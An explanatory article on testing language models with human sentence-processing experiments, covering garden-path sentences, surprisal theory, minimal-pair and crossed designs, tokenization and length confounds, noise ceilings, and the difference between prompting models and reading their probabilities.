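# Testing language models with human sentence-processing experiments: do they share our syntactic preferences?

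## What is a syntactic preference, and how is it measured in people?

A syntactic preference is a tendency to favour one grammatical structure over another when both are possible. People tend to interpret a sentence with more than one possible structure in one way rather than another, and when they speak or write, they tend to choose one construction over another that would serve the same purpose. Psycholinguists, who study how the mind produces and understands language, have measured these preferences in experiments for about half a century. More recently, they have begun to run the same sentences through language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, to test whether a network that learned a language from text favours the same structures as its speakers.

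The sentence "The man hit the dog with the stick" is structurally ambiguous, meaning that the same words in the same order can be grouped in two ways. "With the stick" can belong with the verb, so that the man uses the stick to hit the dog, or with the noun, so that the dog has the stick. Most people think of the first reading. The second becomes considerably more common when "chose" replaces "hit", although the two possible structures stay the same.

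### Grammatical, preferred, easy

A sentence is grammatical if the rules of the language permit it. Both readings of the sentence about the dog are grammatical, so grammar alone cannot explain why people favour one of them. A preference is a matter of degree among grammatical structures, and it can vary with the verb, the plausibility of the scene and the language. Processing difficulty is the time and effort a reader spends, which varies from word to word within a sentence.

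These properties don't always go together. Carson Schütze and Jon Sprouse's *Judgment Data*, a guide to collecting speakers' judgements, gives the example "What did he wanted?", which is ungrammatical but easy to understand. It also discusses "The man that the woman that the dog bit likes eats fish". English grammar allows this sentence (the dog bit the woman, the woman likes the man, the man eats fish), but hardly anyone can follow it at first reading. A phrase can also be difficult without being ambiguous. Readers take longer over "the senator who the reporter attacked" than over "the senator who attacked the reporter", though each phrase has only one possible structure.

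A garden-path sentence begins in a way that leads readers to prefer a structure that a later word rules out. In "The girl fed the lamb remained calm", readers first take the girl to be feeding the lamb. The word "remained" rules out that reading, because the sentence means that somebody fed the lamb to the girl. Readers slow down at "remained", which is evidence that they had assumed the first reading. To measure the slowdown, researchers also time the word in an unambiguous version, "The girl who was fed the lamb remained calm", and subtract that time from the time in the ambiguous sentence. Since the word is the same in both versions, its length and overall frequency don't affect the difference.

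### The tasks

Three of the common tasks measure comprehension as it happens. In one of them, self-paced reading, the participant presses a key to reveal each word while the previous one disappears, and the time between presses is taken as the reading time. The task runs in a web browser, so researchers can recruit hundreds or thousands of people cheaply. Its main weakness is spillover, in which people press the key before they have finished with a word, so the slowdown appears one or more words later, and sometimes not at all on the word that caused it. *Maze Made Easy* (Boyce, Futrell and Levy, 2020) also raises the concern that web participants may be less careful, citing a comparison in which they responded about 180 milliseconds faster than laboratory participants, perhaps because they wanted to be done.

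Eye tracking comes closer to ordinary reading, because participants read freely while a camera records where their eyes rest and for how long. *A beginner's guide to eye tracking for psycholinguistic studies of reading* (Schotter and Dillon, 2025) reports that the eyes stop for 200 to 250 milliseconds on average, skip about 30% of the words, and make 10 to 15% of their jumps backwards. When readers have difficulty, they stop for longer and jump back more often. In 1982, Lyn Frazier and Keith Rayner found both effects in sentences such as "While Mary bathed the baby spat up on the bed", at the words showing that Mary was not bathing the baby. The method needs a laboratory, and it yields many measures at once, which leaves the analyst with difficult choices.

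The maze task is less natural than ordinary reading, but it locates processing difficulty more precisely. At every step the participant must choose between two words, one that continues the sentence and one that does not fit, and a wrong choice ends the sentence. Participants need to understand the earlier words to choose correctly, so the slowdown caused by a difficult word appears mostly at that word. Boyce and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with phrases like "the son of the actress who shot herself", where the last word determines who did the shooting. The maze task produced a clear effect at that word, while only one of eight eye-tracking measures reached statistical significance. In their own work, Boyce and colleagues used a language model to select the wrong words, picking ones to which it gave a very low probability in that position.

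A forced choice between meanings measures a reader's final interpretation. Ball, Mak and colleagues (2025), in *The contribution of learning and memory processes to verb-specific syntactic processing*, showed 24 people sentences like the one about the man, the dog and the stick, each followed by two pictures, and asked which picture fitted. Some verbs favoured the instrument reading ("hit") and others favoured the other reading ("chose"). People chose the instrument picture 73% of the time for verbs like "hit" and 51% for verbs like "chose". Because the pictures appeared only after the sentence had gone, these choices don't show how readers reached their interpretation.

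Sentence completion measures production. The same team gave 100 other people fragments such as "The man chose the lion with the…" and asked for a sensible ending. The gap was much wider in this task, with 84% instrument endings for verbs like "hit" and 34% for verbs like "chose". In an earlier experiment by Rachel Ryskin and colleagues, where people acted out spoken instructions by moving objects on a screen, only 19% of responses to the "chose" group were instrument readings. The picture task had given 51% for the same group. Ball and colleagues suspect that their picture task inflated this figure because they had paired each verb with an object that suited it, such as a telescope for "looked at", which made the instrument reading more tempting. A measured preference therefore depends on the task and materials, and a model that matches people on one of these three figures will miss the other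 two.

In an acceptability rating task, participants read a whole sentence and report how good it sounds, for instance on a scale of 1 to 7, or say which of two sentences sounds better. The judgement comes at the end, as an interpretation does, but it does not reveal which structure the person had in mind. Schütze and Sprouse avoid the older term "grammaticality judgement" because, they argue, speakers have no conscious access to their grammar and can only report an impression. Researchers therefore tell participants to disregard how plausible or likely a sentence is. The format also affects how many participants are needed. In one analysis of 48 textbook contrasts, 11 people were enough to detect nearly all of them when they compared two sentences directly, while open-ended numerical ratings required 35.

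### Language models and surprisal

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text. Given "The man hit the dog with the", it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and the probabilities add up to 1. Most models work with pieces of words, so the probability of a long word is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. The network starts with random settings, and training on a very large body of text adjusts them so that the words that actually come next receive more probability. Nobody writes grammatical rules into it. The probabilities depend on meaning, facts about the world and the style of the passage as well as grammar, so a low probability does not prove that a word is ungrammatical.

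A network that has had only this training is a base model. It only continues text, so it may well follow a question with another question, as an exam paper would. To make an assistant, developers train the network further on examples of requests with good answers, and on judgments of which of two answers is better. The result is an instruction-tuned model, the kind most people know from chatbots. It still assigns probabilities to words, but the later training has shifted them towards what an assistant would write and away from what comes next in ordinary text.

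Psycholinguists usually convert a word's probability given the preceding words into its surprisal, the negative logarithm of that probability. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, and each extra bit means the word was half as likely. A word with probability 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits, a word with probability 1/1024 has 10 bits, and a word that was certain has 0 bits.

According to surprisal theory, the difficulty of a word is proportional to its surprisal. The theory goes back to Hale (2001), *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model*. Hale used a small grammar whose rules had probabilities, most of them based on counts from 500 sentences of newspaper text, and a program that keeps track of every structure compatible with the words so far. Each new word eliminates some structures. Hale proposed that this elimination is the work a reader does, and that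 the work increases with the total probability of the eliminated structures. For the best-known garden-path sentence, "The horse raced past the barn fell", the program gave each of the first six words a surprisal of 1 bit or less. It gave "fell" 5.9 bits, a probability of about 1 in 60, because "fell" rules out the reading in which "raced" is the main verb.

The best-known explanation of why effort should follow the logarithm of a word's probability comes from Levy (2007), *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, which other papers cite by its journal date, 2008. Levy assumed that a reader assigns a probability to every structure the sentence might turn out to have, and that the effort a word takes is the amount by which it changes those probabilities. Suppose that only two complete sentences are still possible, and that the reader gives one a probability of 15/16 and the other 1/16.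 If the next word fits only the unlikely one, its probability was 1/16, so its surprisal is 4 bits. The word also raises the probability of the surviving structure from 1/16 to 1. The standard measure of such a change is relative entropy, which is the average of the logarithm of each structure's new probability divided by its old one, weighted by the new probabilities. Here that is the logarithm of 16, which is also 4 bits.

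The size of the belief change equals the surprisal in general. A word of probability p rules out some structures and multiplies the probability of each remaining structure by 1/p. The average logarithm of this factor is therefore log(1/p), which is the surprisal. This is a theorem, provided that nothing outside the sentence changes while the word arrives. Levy's further claim, that belief change takes time in proportion to its size, is an assumption that needs experimental support. Boyce and Levy provided some in *A-maze of Natural Stories*, where they found that response times in the maze task rise linearly with surprisal when people read whole stories.

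Levy concluded from the proof that if structure affects difficulty only through the probabilities of words, then any two systems that assign the same probabilities predict the same difficulty, however they work internally. This made the later work with neural networks possible, because a network with no explicit grammatical rules can predict a reader's difficulty as long as its probabilities are right.

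The main rival to surprisal theory is the reanalysis account. In its classic form, the reader builds one structure at a time. When a word does not fit, the reader has to abandon that structure and build another, which takes extra time. In surprisal theory, the difficulty of "fell" depends only on its probability. In the reanalysis account, it also depends on how hard the first structure is to undo, so two equally improbable words can have different reading times. Hale's program needed no repair step because it never discarded a structure that might still prove correct. The two ideas can also be combined. In *Surprisal does not explain syntactic disambiguation difficulty*, Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2023) collected self-paced reading times from 2,000 people and found that garden-path sentences slow readers far more than the models' surprisals predict. They take this as a sign that something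 like reanalysis may operate in addition to prediction.

### Why compare models with people

One reason to run these experiments on language models is to find out what the models have learned. A network that leans towards the instrument reading after "hit" and away from it after "chose" has learned, without explicit teaching, something about how particular verbs combine with phrases. Decades of human experiments provide carefully matched sentences for testing this, along with data on how speakers respond to them.

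The other reason is to test theories of human reading, which depend on how probable the next word was for the reader, a quantity nobody can observe directly. The traditional estimate comes from the cloze task, a one-word version of sentence completion in which the share of people who supply a word counts as its probability. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* that this method fails for improbable words, where surprisal theory predicts the largest slowdowns. If none of 100 people supplies a word, its probability might be 1 in 200 or 1 in a million, a surprisal of about 8 bits or 20. A language model gives an estimate in either case.

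When a language model's surprisals fail to predict reading times, surprisal theory may be wrong, or the theory may be right and the model's expectations unlike a reader's. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen set out both possibilities in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026). Critics think the field has grown careless about this. *Surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) contrasts early versions of surprisal theory, which made explicit commitments about how the language-processing system works, with the present habit of computing surprisal from dozens or hundreds of language models as if they were interchangeable. Another critique is titled *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026). The charge of tautology has an obvious basis, because if researchers may pick the reader's probabilities after seeing the reading times, some set of probabilities will fit any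 result. Using a model trained on ordinary text, and chosen before anyone looks at the reading times, removes that freedom.

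## How is a human experiment turned into a test for a language model?

In a psycholinguistic experiment, researchers take a measurement at a chosen point in matched versions of a sentence and compare the results. To run the experiment on a language model, they give it the same sentences and record word probabilities instead of key presses or answers. Several decisions in this procedure affect the result.

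### One item, step by step

Researchers usually start from published sentences, because human data for them already exist. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026), for example, combines sentences from recent reading studies, a public test collection, and the printed appendix of a 2001 experiment. Sentences from different sources aren't interchangeable. Two of the paper's sets differed by about 2.6 bits in how strongly their verbs raised the probability of an object, and the analysis had to allow for this.

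Published items seldom suit every comparison, so researchers often rewrite them. *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation difficulty* (Huang, Arehalli and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of their study of 2,000 readers, describes how the team wrote its sentences. Each set contains all three types of garden path, which share the critical word and the two words after it ("remained relatively calm"). The team searched a large corpus to confirm that writers had used each verb in the misleading form. They had people rate the unambiguous versions for plausibility and revised the sentences until every condition averaged above 5 on a 7-point scale. They also checked that every word appeared in the vocabularies of two standard training corpora, so that unfamiliar words would not distort a model's results.

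The next step is to write a minimal pair, two versions of a sentence that differ only in the feature under test. For an intransitive-verb garden path, these could be "When the girl attacked the lamb remained calm" and "When the girl attacked, the lamb remained calm". The comma shows that the lamb is not the object of "attacked".

The critical word is "remained", the first word that rules out the object reading in the version without a comma. The critical word is harder to choose in other constructions. For example, "the bus driver that the kids followed" and "the bus driver that followed the kids" contain the same words in a different order. Huang and colleagues preregistered the verb as the critical word, then decided this was a mistake and chose "the" instead, where the reader first learns which structure it is. When the critical region has several words, researchers add up their surprisals.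 A single word is cleaner, and *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance* (2025) describes test sentences rebuilt partly for that reason.

The researcher gives the model the text before the critical word and records the probability it assigns to that word. Suppose a model gives "remained" a probability of 1/1024 without the comma and 1/64 with it. (These figures are invented, like those in the table below.) The surprisals are 10 bits and 6 bits, so the garden-path effect for this item is 4 bits. The researcher repeats this for a few dozen items and tests whether the difference holds across them. To compare the result with reading times, the researcher also converts bits into milliseconds using a regression fitted on ordinary sentences, as Timkey and colleagues do.

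### Crossing two factors

The 4 bits might come from the missing comma alone, whatever the lamb's role in the sentence. Edited English usually has a comma after an opening clause of this kind, so a model may give lower probabilities to whatever follows when the comma is missing. To separate the two explanations, researchers add a second pair of sentences with a verb that cannot take an object, such as "struggled". In this pair, the lamb cannot be the verb's object with or without the comma. The design now has two factors, the verb and the comma, with two values each, so researchers call it a 2×2 or crossed design.

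| Invented probability of "remained" | No comma | Comma | Effect of leaving out the comma |
|---|---|---|---|
| "When the girl attacked(,) the lamb…" | 1/1024 (10 bits) | 1/64 (6 bits) | 4 bits |
| "When the girl struggled(,) the lamb…" | 1/256 (8 bits) | 1/128 (7 bits) | 1 bit |

The result of interest is the difference between the differences:

[S(attacked, no comma) − S(attacked, comma)] − [S(struggled, no comma) − S(struggled, comma)] = 4 − 1 = 3 bits

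The frequency and length of "remained" cancel out, as they do in a simple pair. The general effect of missing punctuation appears with both verbs, so the second subtraction removes it. The choice of verb also affects the probability of "remained". In the table, the word is one bit less probable after "struggled" than after "attacked" even with the comma, perhaps because a calm lamb fits less well into a scene of struggle. Comparing only the two sentences without commas would therefore give 10 − 8 = 2 bits and underestimate the effect.

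The subtraction works on logarithms, so it removes a confound completely only if that confound multiplies the probability by the same factor in both rows. If writers leave out the comma more often after some verbs than after others, part of the 3 bits could still reflect punctuation.

Sometimes the crossed design is necessary. "As the doctor studied the textbook, the nurse walked into the office" and "As the doctor studied the textbook." have different endings, so their surprisals are not comparable. Adding the same two sentences without "as" gives each ending its own baseline, which makes a comparison possible.

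### The study that set the pattern

Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects*, used this design to test whether a network keeps track of where it is in a sentence, for instance inside a subordinate clause that still needs a main clause. They measured surprisal in place of reading time and took the expected pattern from published human results, without running any human participants themselves.

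They tested four models. Two were large LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a design that was common before today's transformer models. An LSTM reads one word at a time and stores a summary of the preceding text in a fixed-size set of numbers. The first LSTM, JRNN, was trained on about 800 million words, and the second, GRNN, on about 90 million words of Wikipedia. The third model, a recurrent neural network grammar (RNNG), builds an explicit tree of the sentence while it assigns probabilities. It was trained on only about 1 million words, from a collection in which linguists had marked each sentence's structure. The fourth, TinyLSTM, was trained on the same words without the markings, so comparing it with the RNNG shows what explicit structure adds. Comparing it with JRNN and GRNN gives a less clear measure of what more text adds, because those two networks were also much bigger.

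Their 23 subordinate-clause items followed the pattern of the doctor and the textbook. In all four models, an opening "as" made the later main clause less surprising. A model that had fully learned the rule should also penalise a sentence that begins with "as" and ends without a main clause. Only GRNN and the RNNG did so. JRNN did not, despite being trained on nine times as much text as GRNN, so the amount of text cannot fully explain the difference. When the researchers lengthened the subordinate clause with extra phrases, GRNN's expectation of a main clause gradually weakened. The RNNG maintained this expectation most strongly in all but one construction.

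The 32 intransitive-verb items crossed the same factors as the table above, in sentences like "When the dog scratched the vet with his new assistant took off the muzzle". All four models gave higher surprisal at "took off" without the comma, though the effect was very small in TinyLSTM. Only the two large LSTMs showed a smaller effect after "struggled" than after "scratched", so they had learned which verbs take objects, and their predictions still reflected this six words later. Psychologists have disagreed about whether people use this information while reading, so it is unclear how much the other two models differ from human readers.

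Another 32 items varied the length of the misleading stretch, as in "As the author wrote the book describing Babylon in ancient times grew". People have more trouble the longer they have held the wrong reading. None of the models showed this. The garden-path effect shrank with length in GRNN and TinyLSTM and did not change reliably in JRNN or the RNNG. This is an early case in which models show the same effect as people, but the effect does not grow under the same conditions.

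The 29 reduced-relative items crossed the presence of "who was" with the form of the verb. "The woman brought the sandwich from the kitchen tripped on the carpet" misleads readers because "brought" could be the main verb. "The woman given the sandwich from the kitchen tripped on the carpet" should not mislead them, because "given" could not be the main verb. Leaving out "who was" raised surprisal at "tripped" by 3.6 bits in GRNN, 2.8 in the RNNG, 1.9 in JRNN and 0.3 in TinyLSTM. As expected, the effect was larger for "brought" than for "given" in all models but TinyLSTM. But the other three models also showed a reliable effect for "given", even though the grammar rules out the wrong reading. Futrell and colleagues concluded that the networks treated the verb form as a noisy cue to the structure.

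An earlier paper, *RNNs as psycholinguistic subjects* (Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues, 2018), had tried the method on JRNN, GRNN and a Japanese LSTM, with more kinds of sentence. One experiment varied whether the subject could plausibly perform the action. "The witness examined by the lawyer" is more misleading than "the evidence examined by the lawyer", since witnesses can examine things and evidence cannot. GRNN's surprisals reflected the difference, but JRNN's did not reliably do so. The models did badly on words that depend on a particular earlier word. English allows "ever" in "No bill that the senator likes has ever found any support" but not in "The bill that no senator likes has ever found any support", where "no" is in the wrong place. In both English models, a "no" in the wrong place still made "ever" less surprising. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization* (2020)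 later enlarged the collection of tests, aiming to do for syntax what large benchmarks had done for meaning.

### Four measures and the tasks they stand for

Surprisal at a word is the measure in all of these garden-path tests:

S(wᵢ) = −log₂ P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

Surprisal stands in for reading time. The match is loose partly because of spillover in human reading times, where difficulty at one word slows reading of the words after it. Researchers also sometimes use surprisal where the human study measured something else. *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (2026) mentions that many experiments on agreement errors, including some it relies on, collected acceptability ratings and no reading times.

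For ratings, the closer counterpart is the probability of the whole sentence. Its logarithm is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, and the test compares two versions:

Δ = log P(sentence A) − log P(sentence B)

Critics object that probability is not the same thing as grammaticality. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, answer with a small theory of where sentences come from. A speaker has a message m, which has some probability P(m), and usually expresses it grammatically. With a small probability ε the speaker makes an error, and there are K possible errors to make. Then, approximately:

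P(grammatical version) = P(m) × (1 − ε)

P(version with one error) = P(m) × ε × (1 − ε) / K

Dividing the first by the second gives K/ε. The probability of the message cancels, leaving only how much the error lowers the probability of the sentence. This holds only when both versions express the same message, which is why the pair has to be minimal. Otherwise, a difference in how probable the messages are can easily outweigh the effect of the error. GPT-2, a transformer model from 2019, gave a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", because people rarely write about several moons.

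The theory predicts that a model's probabilities will separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences well within matched pairs but poorly across unmatched sentences. Hu and colleagues confirmed this on about 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese. GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B gave the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability about 80% of the time. When the researchers pooled all the English sentences, the probabilities separated the two groups poorly, scoring at most 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Within pairs, differences in log-probability correlated with differences in human ratings.

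For preferences between two grammatical sentences, Δ means something slightly different. Hu and colleagues count the choice of construction as part of the message, so in their sense "Sam gave the children presents" and "Sam gave presents to the children" express different messages. Neither sentence contains an error, so Δ measures the preference itself, which is how much more probable one wording is than the other.

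A sentence's probability is still only loosely comparable to an acceptability rating. *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?* (2020) lists meaning, context and sentence length among the factors that affect acceptability, and probability also reflects plausibility, which raters try to ignore. Asking a model for its judgement in words is a different test, because the answer also depends on whether the model has learned what "grammatical" means.

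The log-odds of two matched continuations compares two ways of going on from the same beginning c:

log₂ [P(a | c) / P(b | c)] = S(b) − S(a)

Experiments on interpretation ask people to choose between two meanings. A base model doesn't directly show which meaning it has assigned to a sentence, so researchers look for continuations that fit only one of them. The 2018 paper uses "The lumberjack who is related to the hairdresser cut himself" and the same sentence with "herself". The pronoun must refer to the lumberjack, the subject of "cut". If a model has learned both that rule and the gender stereotypes, "himself" should be the less surprising ending whoever the lumberjack is related to. In JRNN, the relative's gender stereotype affected how surprising the pronoun was as much as the lumberjack's did. Choosing between two pictures after a sentence has ended is quite different from predicting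 the next word. One of the two continuations may also be a more common word in general, but researchers can measure the same two words in a neutral sentence and subtract that bias.

Proportions in sampled text stand for sentence completion. The researcher lets the model continue a fragment many times, choosing each word at random according to its probability, and counts the share of continuations with a given structure:

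p = (continuations with the structure) / (all scorable continuations)

Futrell and colleagues took nine continuations for each of 20 fragments like "The author who the editor…", which needs two more verb phrases, and for each of 20 like "The manuscript that the author who the editor…", which needs three. They graded the results by hand. Both LSTMs usually produced the two verb phrases, but neither reliably produced the three. According to unpublished figures they cite, people complete the simpler type correctly nearly 100% of the time and the harder type 40 to 60% of the time. Like people, the models had more difficulty with the harder type, but they did worse than people on both. Completion is the closest of the four measures to its human task, but a participant told to write a sensible ending can plan and correct the sentence, while a model adds one word at a time. Completion also works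 poorly for rare structures, since a structure with a probability of 1 in 1,000 appears about once in 1,000 samples.

### Technical traps

**Words and tokens.** Language models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common words are a single token. *Words, Subwords, and Morphemes* (2023) found that 94% of the words in a corpus of newspaper text were left whole, or 89% excluding function words such as "the". Other words can be split in odd places. GPT-2's vocabulary splits "tulips" into "tul" and "ips", and in a simple model built on those pieces, "bulbs" was harder to predict after "tulips" than in a model that used meaningful parts of words.

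The space between words causes a less obvious problem. In most vocabularies, a token includes the space before a word but not the space after it, so the model's probability for "mat" also covers every longer word that starts with the token "mat". Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, give the example "I was a matron in France". As usually calculated, the probability of "matron" there can never be higher than that of "mat", even though "I was a mat" makes little sense. The improbability of the word ending at "mat" is counted toward the next word instead.

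This matters for garden paths because the same thing happens with commas. Take a sentence in which readers wrongly treat "the room" as an object and the critical word "turned" comes next. GPT-2 gives a high probability to a comma after "room", since under the object reading the opening clause would end there. No comma comes, and the usual calculation charges the surprise to "turned". People in a self-paced reading study can already see, while they are on "room", that it has no comma. Oh and Schuler's correction assigns each space to the word before it:

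P′(word) = P(word) × P(space after the word) / P(space before the word)

For 24 items with intransitive verbs, the correction reduced the garden-path effects that GPT-2 models predicted on the two words after the critical word. This made the gap between the models and human readers wider than researchers had thought.

Giulianelli, DuSell and colleagues (2024) do not accept this remedy. In *On the Proper Treatment of Tokenization in Psycholinguistics*, they argue that tokens have no place in a theory of reading, because experimenters write sentences in characters, without reference to a model's vocabulary. They propose adding up the probabilities of all token sequences that spell the same characters, then computing surprisal for whatever stretch of text the experiment requires. They see no reason to prefer the space after a word, since eye-tracking studies usually count the space before it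 as part of the word.

The measured effect also depends partly on the size of the model's vocabulary, an engineering choice that has nothing to do with syntax. Oh and Schuler (2024), in *The Impact of Token Granularity on the Predictive Power of Language Model Surprisal*, trained otherwise similar models with vocabularies from 256 to 128,000 tokens. Surprisal predicted reading times for ordinary text best with a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, but models with larger vocabularies generally gave higher surprisal at the critical words of garden-path sentences.

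**Length.** Every extra word lowers the probability of a sentence. "The girl who was fed the lamb remained calm" has two more words than its ambiguous partner, so a comparison of whole sentences is biased against the version that people find easier. Measuring at the critical word avoids this. When a test needs whole sentences, researchers adjust the score, most simply by dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024) also gives a milder version, in which N is the number of tokens and α is usually 0.8:

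log P(sentence) / ((5 + N) / 6)^α

Another adjustment subtracts each word's general frequency before averaging, so that rare words don't count against a sentence. Each of these adjustments introduces a bias. Dividing by length, for example, favors sentences padded with very predictable words, because those words raise the average.

**Published items in the training data.** The sentence "The horse raced past the barn fell" appears in many papers and textbooks. A model may give "fell" a high probability because the sentence was in its training data, and the garden-path effect will then look too small. There is little direct evidence on sentence-processing items, but the problem does occur elsewhere in psychology. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) reports that models could recall items from well-known personality and psychology questionnaires and adjust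 their answers to reach a target score. However, *Centaur* (2024), which presents a model of human behaviour in many psychology experiments, tested its experiment prompts for the statistical signature of memorised text and found none.

The safest way to avoid testing a model on sentences it may have seen in training is to write new ones that follow the pattern of the originals. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) also suggests searching the training data, where the developer has published it, or using datasets that appeared after the model's cutoff date, though outsiders cannot verify that date. Researchers who train their own models can remove overlapping text, as Oh and Schuler did with a Wikipedia article that overlapped with the passages people had read.

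A model trained on the writing of millions of people may be closer to an average of speakers than to a single participant. A significance test over 24 items shows that an effect is consistent across sentences for one model, but not that a model trained on other text or from another random start would behave the same way. Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models*, imitated a group of participants by making 50 variants of each model, with a random tenth of the units switched off in each. They found that testing a single model tended to overstate human-like effects. They did not claim that the variants differ from one another as people do, and they probably don't, since all 50 share the same training.

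The same caution applies to the test items, because results from a fixed list of words may not hold for other words. Psychologists have known this since the 1970s, and *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) applies the point to language models, adding that rewording that makes no difference to people can still change a model's behavior. Human data vary across both sentences and people. *Bayesian Statistical Modeling with Predictors from LLMs* (2024) observes that a model makes a separate prediction for each sentence but has no participants who could differ from one another.

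### What counts as a match

The weakest kind of match is one of direction, where the model assigns higher surprisal to the ambiguous version than to the unambiguous one, and people read the ambiguous version more slowly. Futrell and colleagues tested for this kind of match. It shows something about what a network has learned, but many different theories of reading would predict it.

A stricter test is whether a model's effects rank constructions in the same order of difficulty as people's do, whatever the size of the effects. Huang and colleagues measured people's average slowdown on the word after the critical one as 202 milliseconds for reduced-relative garden paths, 150 for intransitive-verb ones and 64 for clause-complement ones.

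In its strong form, surprisal theory requires the predicted effect to be the right size. If surprisal is the whole explanation, the number of milliseconds per bit in ordinary sentences must also hold for garden paths, and the predicted slowdown must equal the observed one. In practice, a model can meet one of the three standards and fail the other two. van Schijndel and Linzen (2021) found that surprisal predicted that garden-path effects exist but got both their size and their order wrong, and *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026) still tries to explain those two failures. The failures are in models trained in the ordinary way, and Yoshida and colleagues showed that further training on garden-path sentences can produce a model whose surprisals do account for the human slowdown.

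The last standard is whether a model's effects are largest for the sentences that people find hardest, as measured by a correlation across items. Among Huang and colleagues' intransitive-verb items, for example, the slowdown ranged from 59 milliseconds for one sentence to 258 for another.

No model can reach a correlation of 1, because the human figures are themselves noisy. To estimate how high a model could get, Huang and colleagues split their participants at random into two halves, calculated the effect for every item in each half, and correlated the two sets of results. They repeated this 15 times and averaged the correlations. Because each half contains only half of the data, they then applied a standard correction for the full sample:

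reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

If the halves correlate at 0.68, for instance, the reliability is 1.36 / 1.68, or 0.81. Huang and colleagues used the reliability as the noise ceiling and divided each model's correlation by it. In theory, a predictor with no noise of its own can correlate with noisy data up to the square root of the data's reliability, which would be 0.9 here. Dividing by the lower ceiling makes each model's correlation look better.

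The ceilings varied a lot between constructions. They were 0.81 to 0.84 for the three garden paths, 0.56 for object relative clauses such as "the bus driver that the kids followed", 0.45 for agreement errors and 0.44 for high attachment. For low attachment the ceiling was 0.18, so even data from 2,000 readers did not reliably show which sentences were harder, and there is hardly any item pattern for a model to match.

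A high ceiling does not guarantee an informative test either. The ceiling for the ordinary filler sentences was 0.99, and the models' predictions came fairly close to it. But a baseline that used only the length, frequency and position of the words did about as well as the models that included surprisal, so we can learn little from the good fit about what the language models contributed.

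## Does it matter whether a model is asked for a judgement or its probabilities are read?

All four measures above come from the probabilities a model gives to words. A simpler method, called prompting, is to ask the model directly. A researcher can type "Is this sentence acceptable?", or show the model "the nephew of the teacher that was divorced" and add "Who was divorced?" Prompting looks like the fairer comparison because experimenters ask people the same questions. The two methods often give different results for the same model and the same sentences, and part of the argument over whether models have a human-like grammar depends on which method researchers chose.

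### The same sentences tested both ways

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, ran both methods on six models: three sizes of Flan-T5, an open model, and three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. For syntax they used 735 minimal pairs, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". The direct method compares the probabilities of the two sentences. In one prompted version, they gave the model a single sentence, asked whether it was a good sentence of English, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word. In another, they gave it both sentences, numbered, and compared the probabilities of "1" and "2", averaging over both orders of the sentences. Two further experiments tested how models predict a sentence's last word and whether they prefer a plausible ending to an implausible one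 ("The archer released the arrow" or "the interview").

Reading the model's probabilities directly was nearly always the most accurate method. The preferences it gave correlated most strongly with those from prompting when the prompt asked which word came next, and more weakly when it asked for a judgement of a whole sentence. A small trial in Chinese found prompting more accurate. GPT-3.5 chose the right sentence in about 60% of pairs by probability and 80% when asked to compare the two sentences.

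Part of the gap comes from the number of sentences tested at once, rather than from asking for a judgement. The direct method always compares two sentences, while a yes/no question concerns only one. When Hu and Levy put both sentences in the prompt, accuracy rose for every model that had been above chance.

The rest of the gap probably comes from what a question requires beyond grammar, such as understanding the request and reporting a verdict. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) reports that models asked for a judgement typically begin by paraphrasing or translating the sentence, and that the paraphrase often loses the feature being tested. So a wrong answer doesn't show that the model lacks the rule. Hu and Levy suggest that a model's probabilities correspond to what linguists call competence (knowledge of a language) and its answers to performance (the use of that knowledge under particular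 conditions).

### The dispute over yes and no

The best-known dispute over the two methods appeared in *PNAS*. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked two GPT-3 models (davinci2 and davinci3) and an early ChatGPT whether sentences were grammatically correct in English. They used 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, covering eight constructions, and gave each sentence to each model ten times. Eighty people also judged each sentence ten times.

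The models were right 57% of the time. None beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences, because davinci2 answered yes 60% of the time, ChatGPT 75% and davinci3 89%. The models also gave a different answer from the previous one on roughly a fifth of repetitions. People were far more accurate on the ungrammatical sentences, and their answers became steadier with repetition. Dentella and colleagues concluded that these models could not serve as models of the human language capacity.

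The instability is weaker evidence than it looks. A chatbot on its default settings draws its answer at random according to its probabilities. If it gives one answer a probability of 0.88 and the other 0.12, two consecutive answers will differ about 21% of the time (2 × 0.88 × 0.12), so a fixed, graded preference would look like wavering. The human participants saw all ten repetitions within about nine minutes and could remember their earlier answers. The bias towards "yes" is harder to dismiss.

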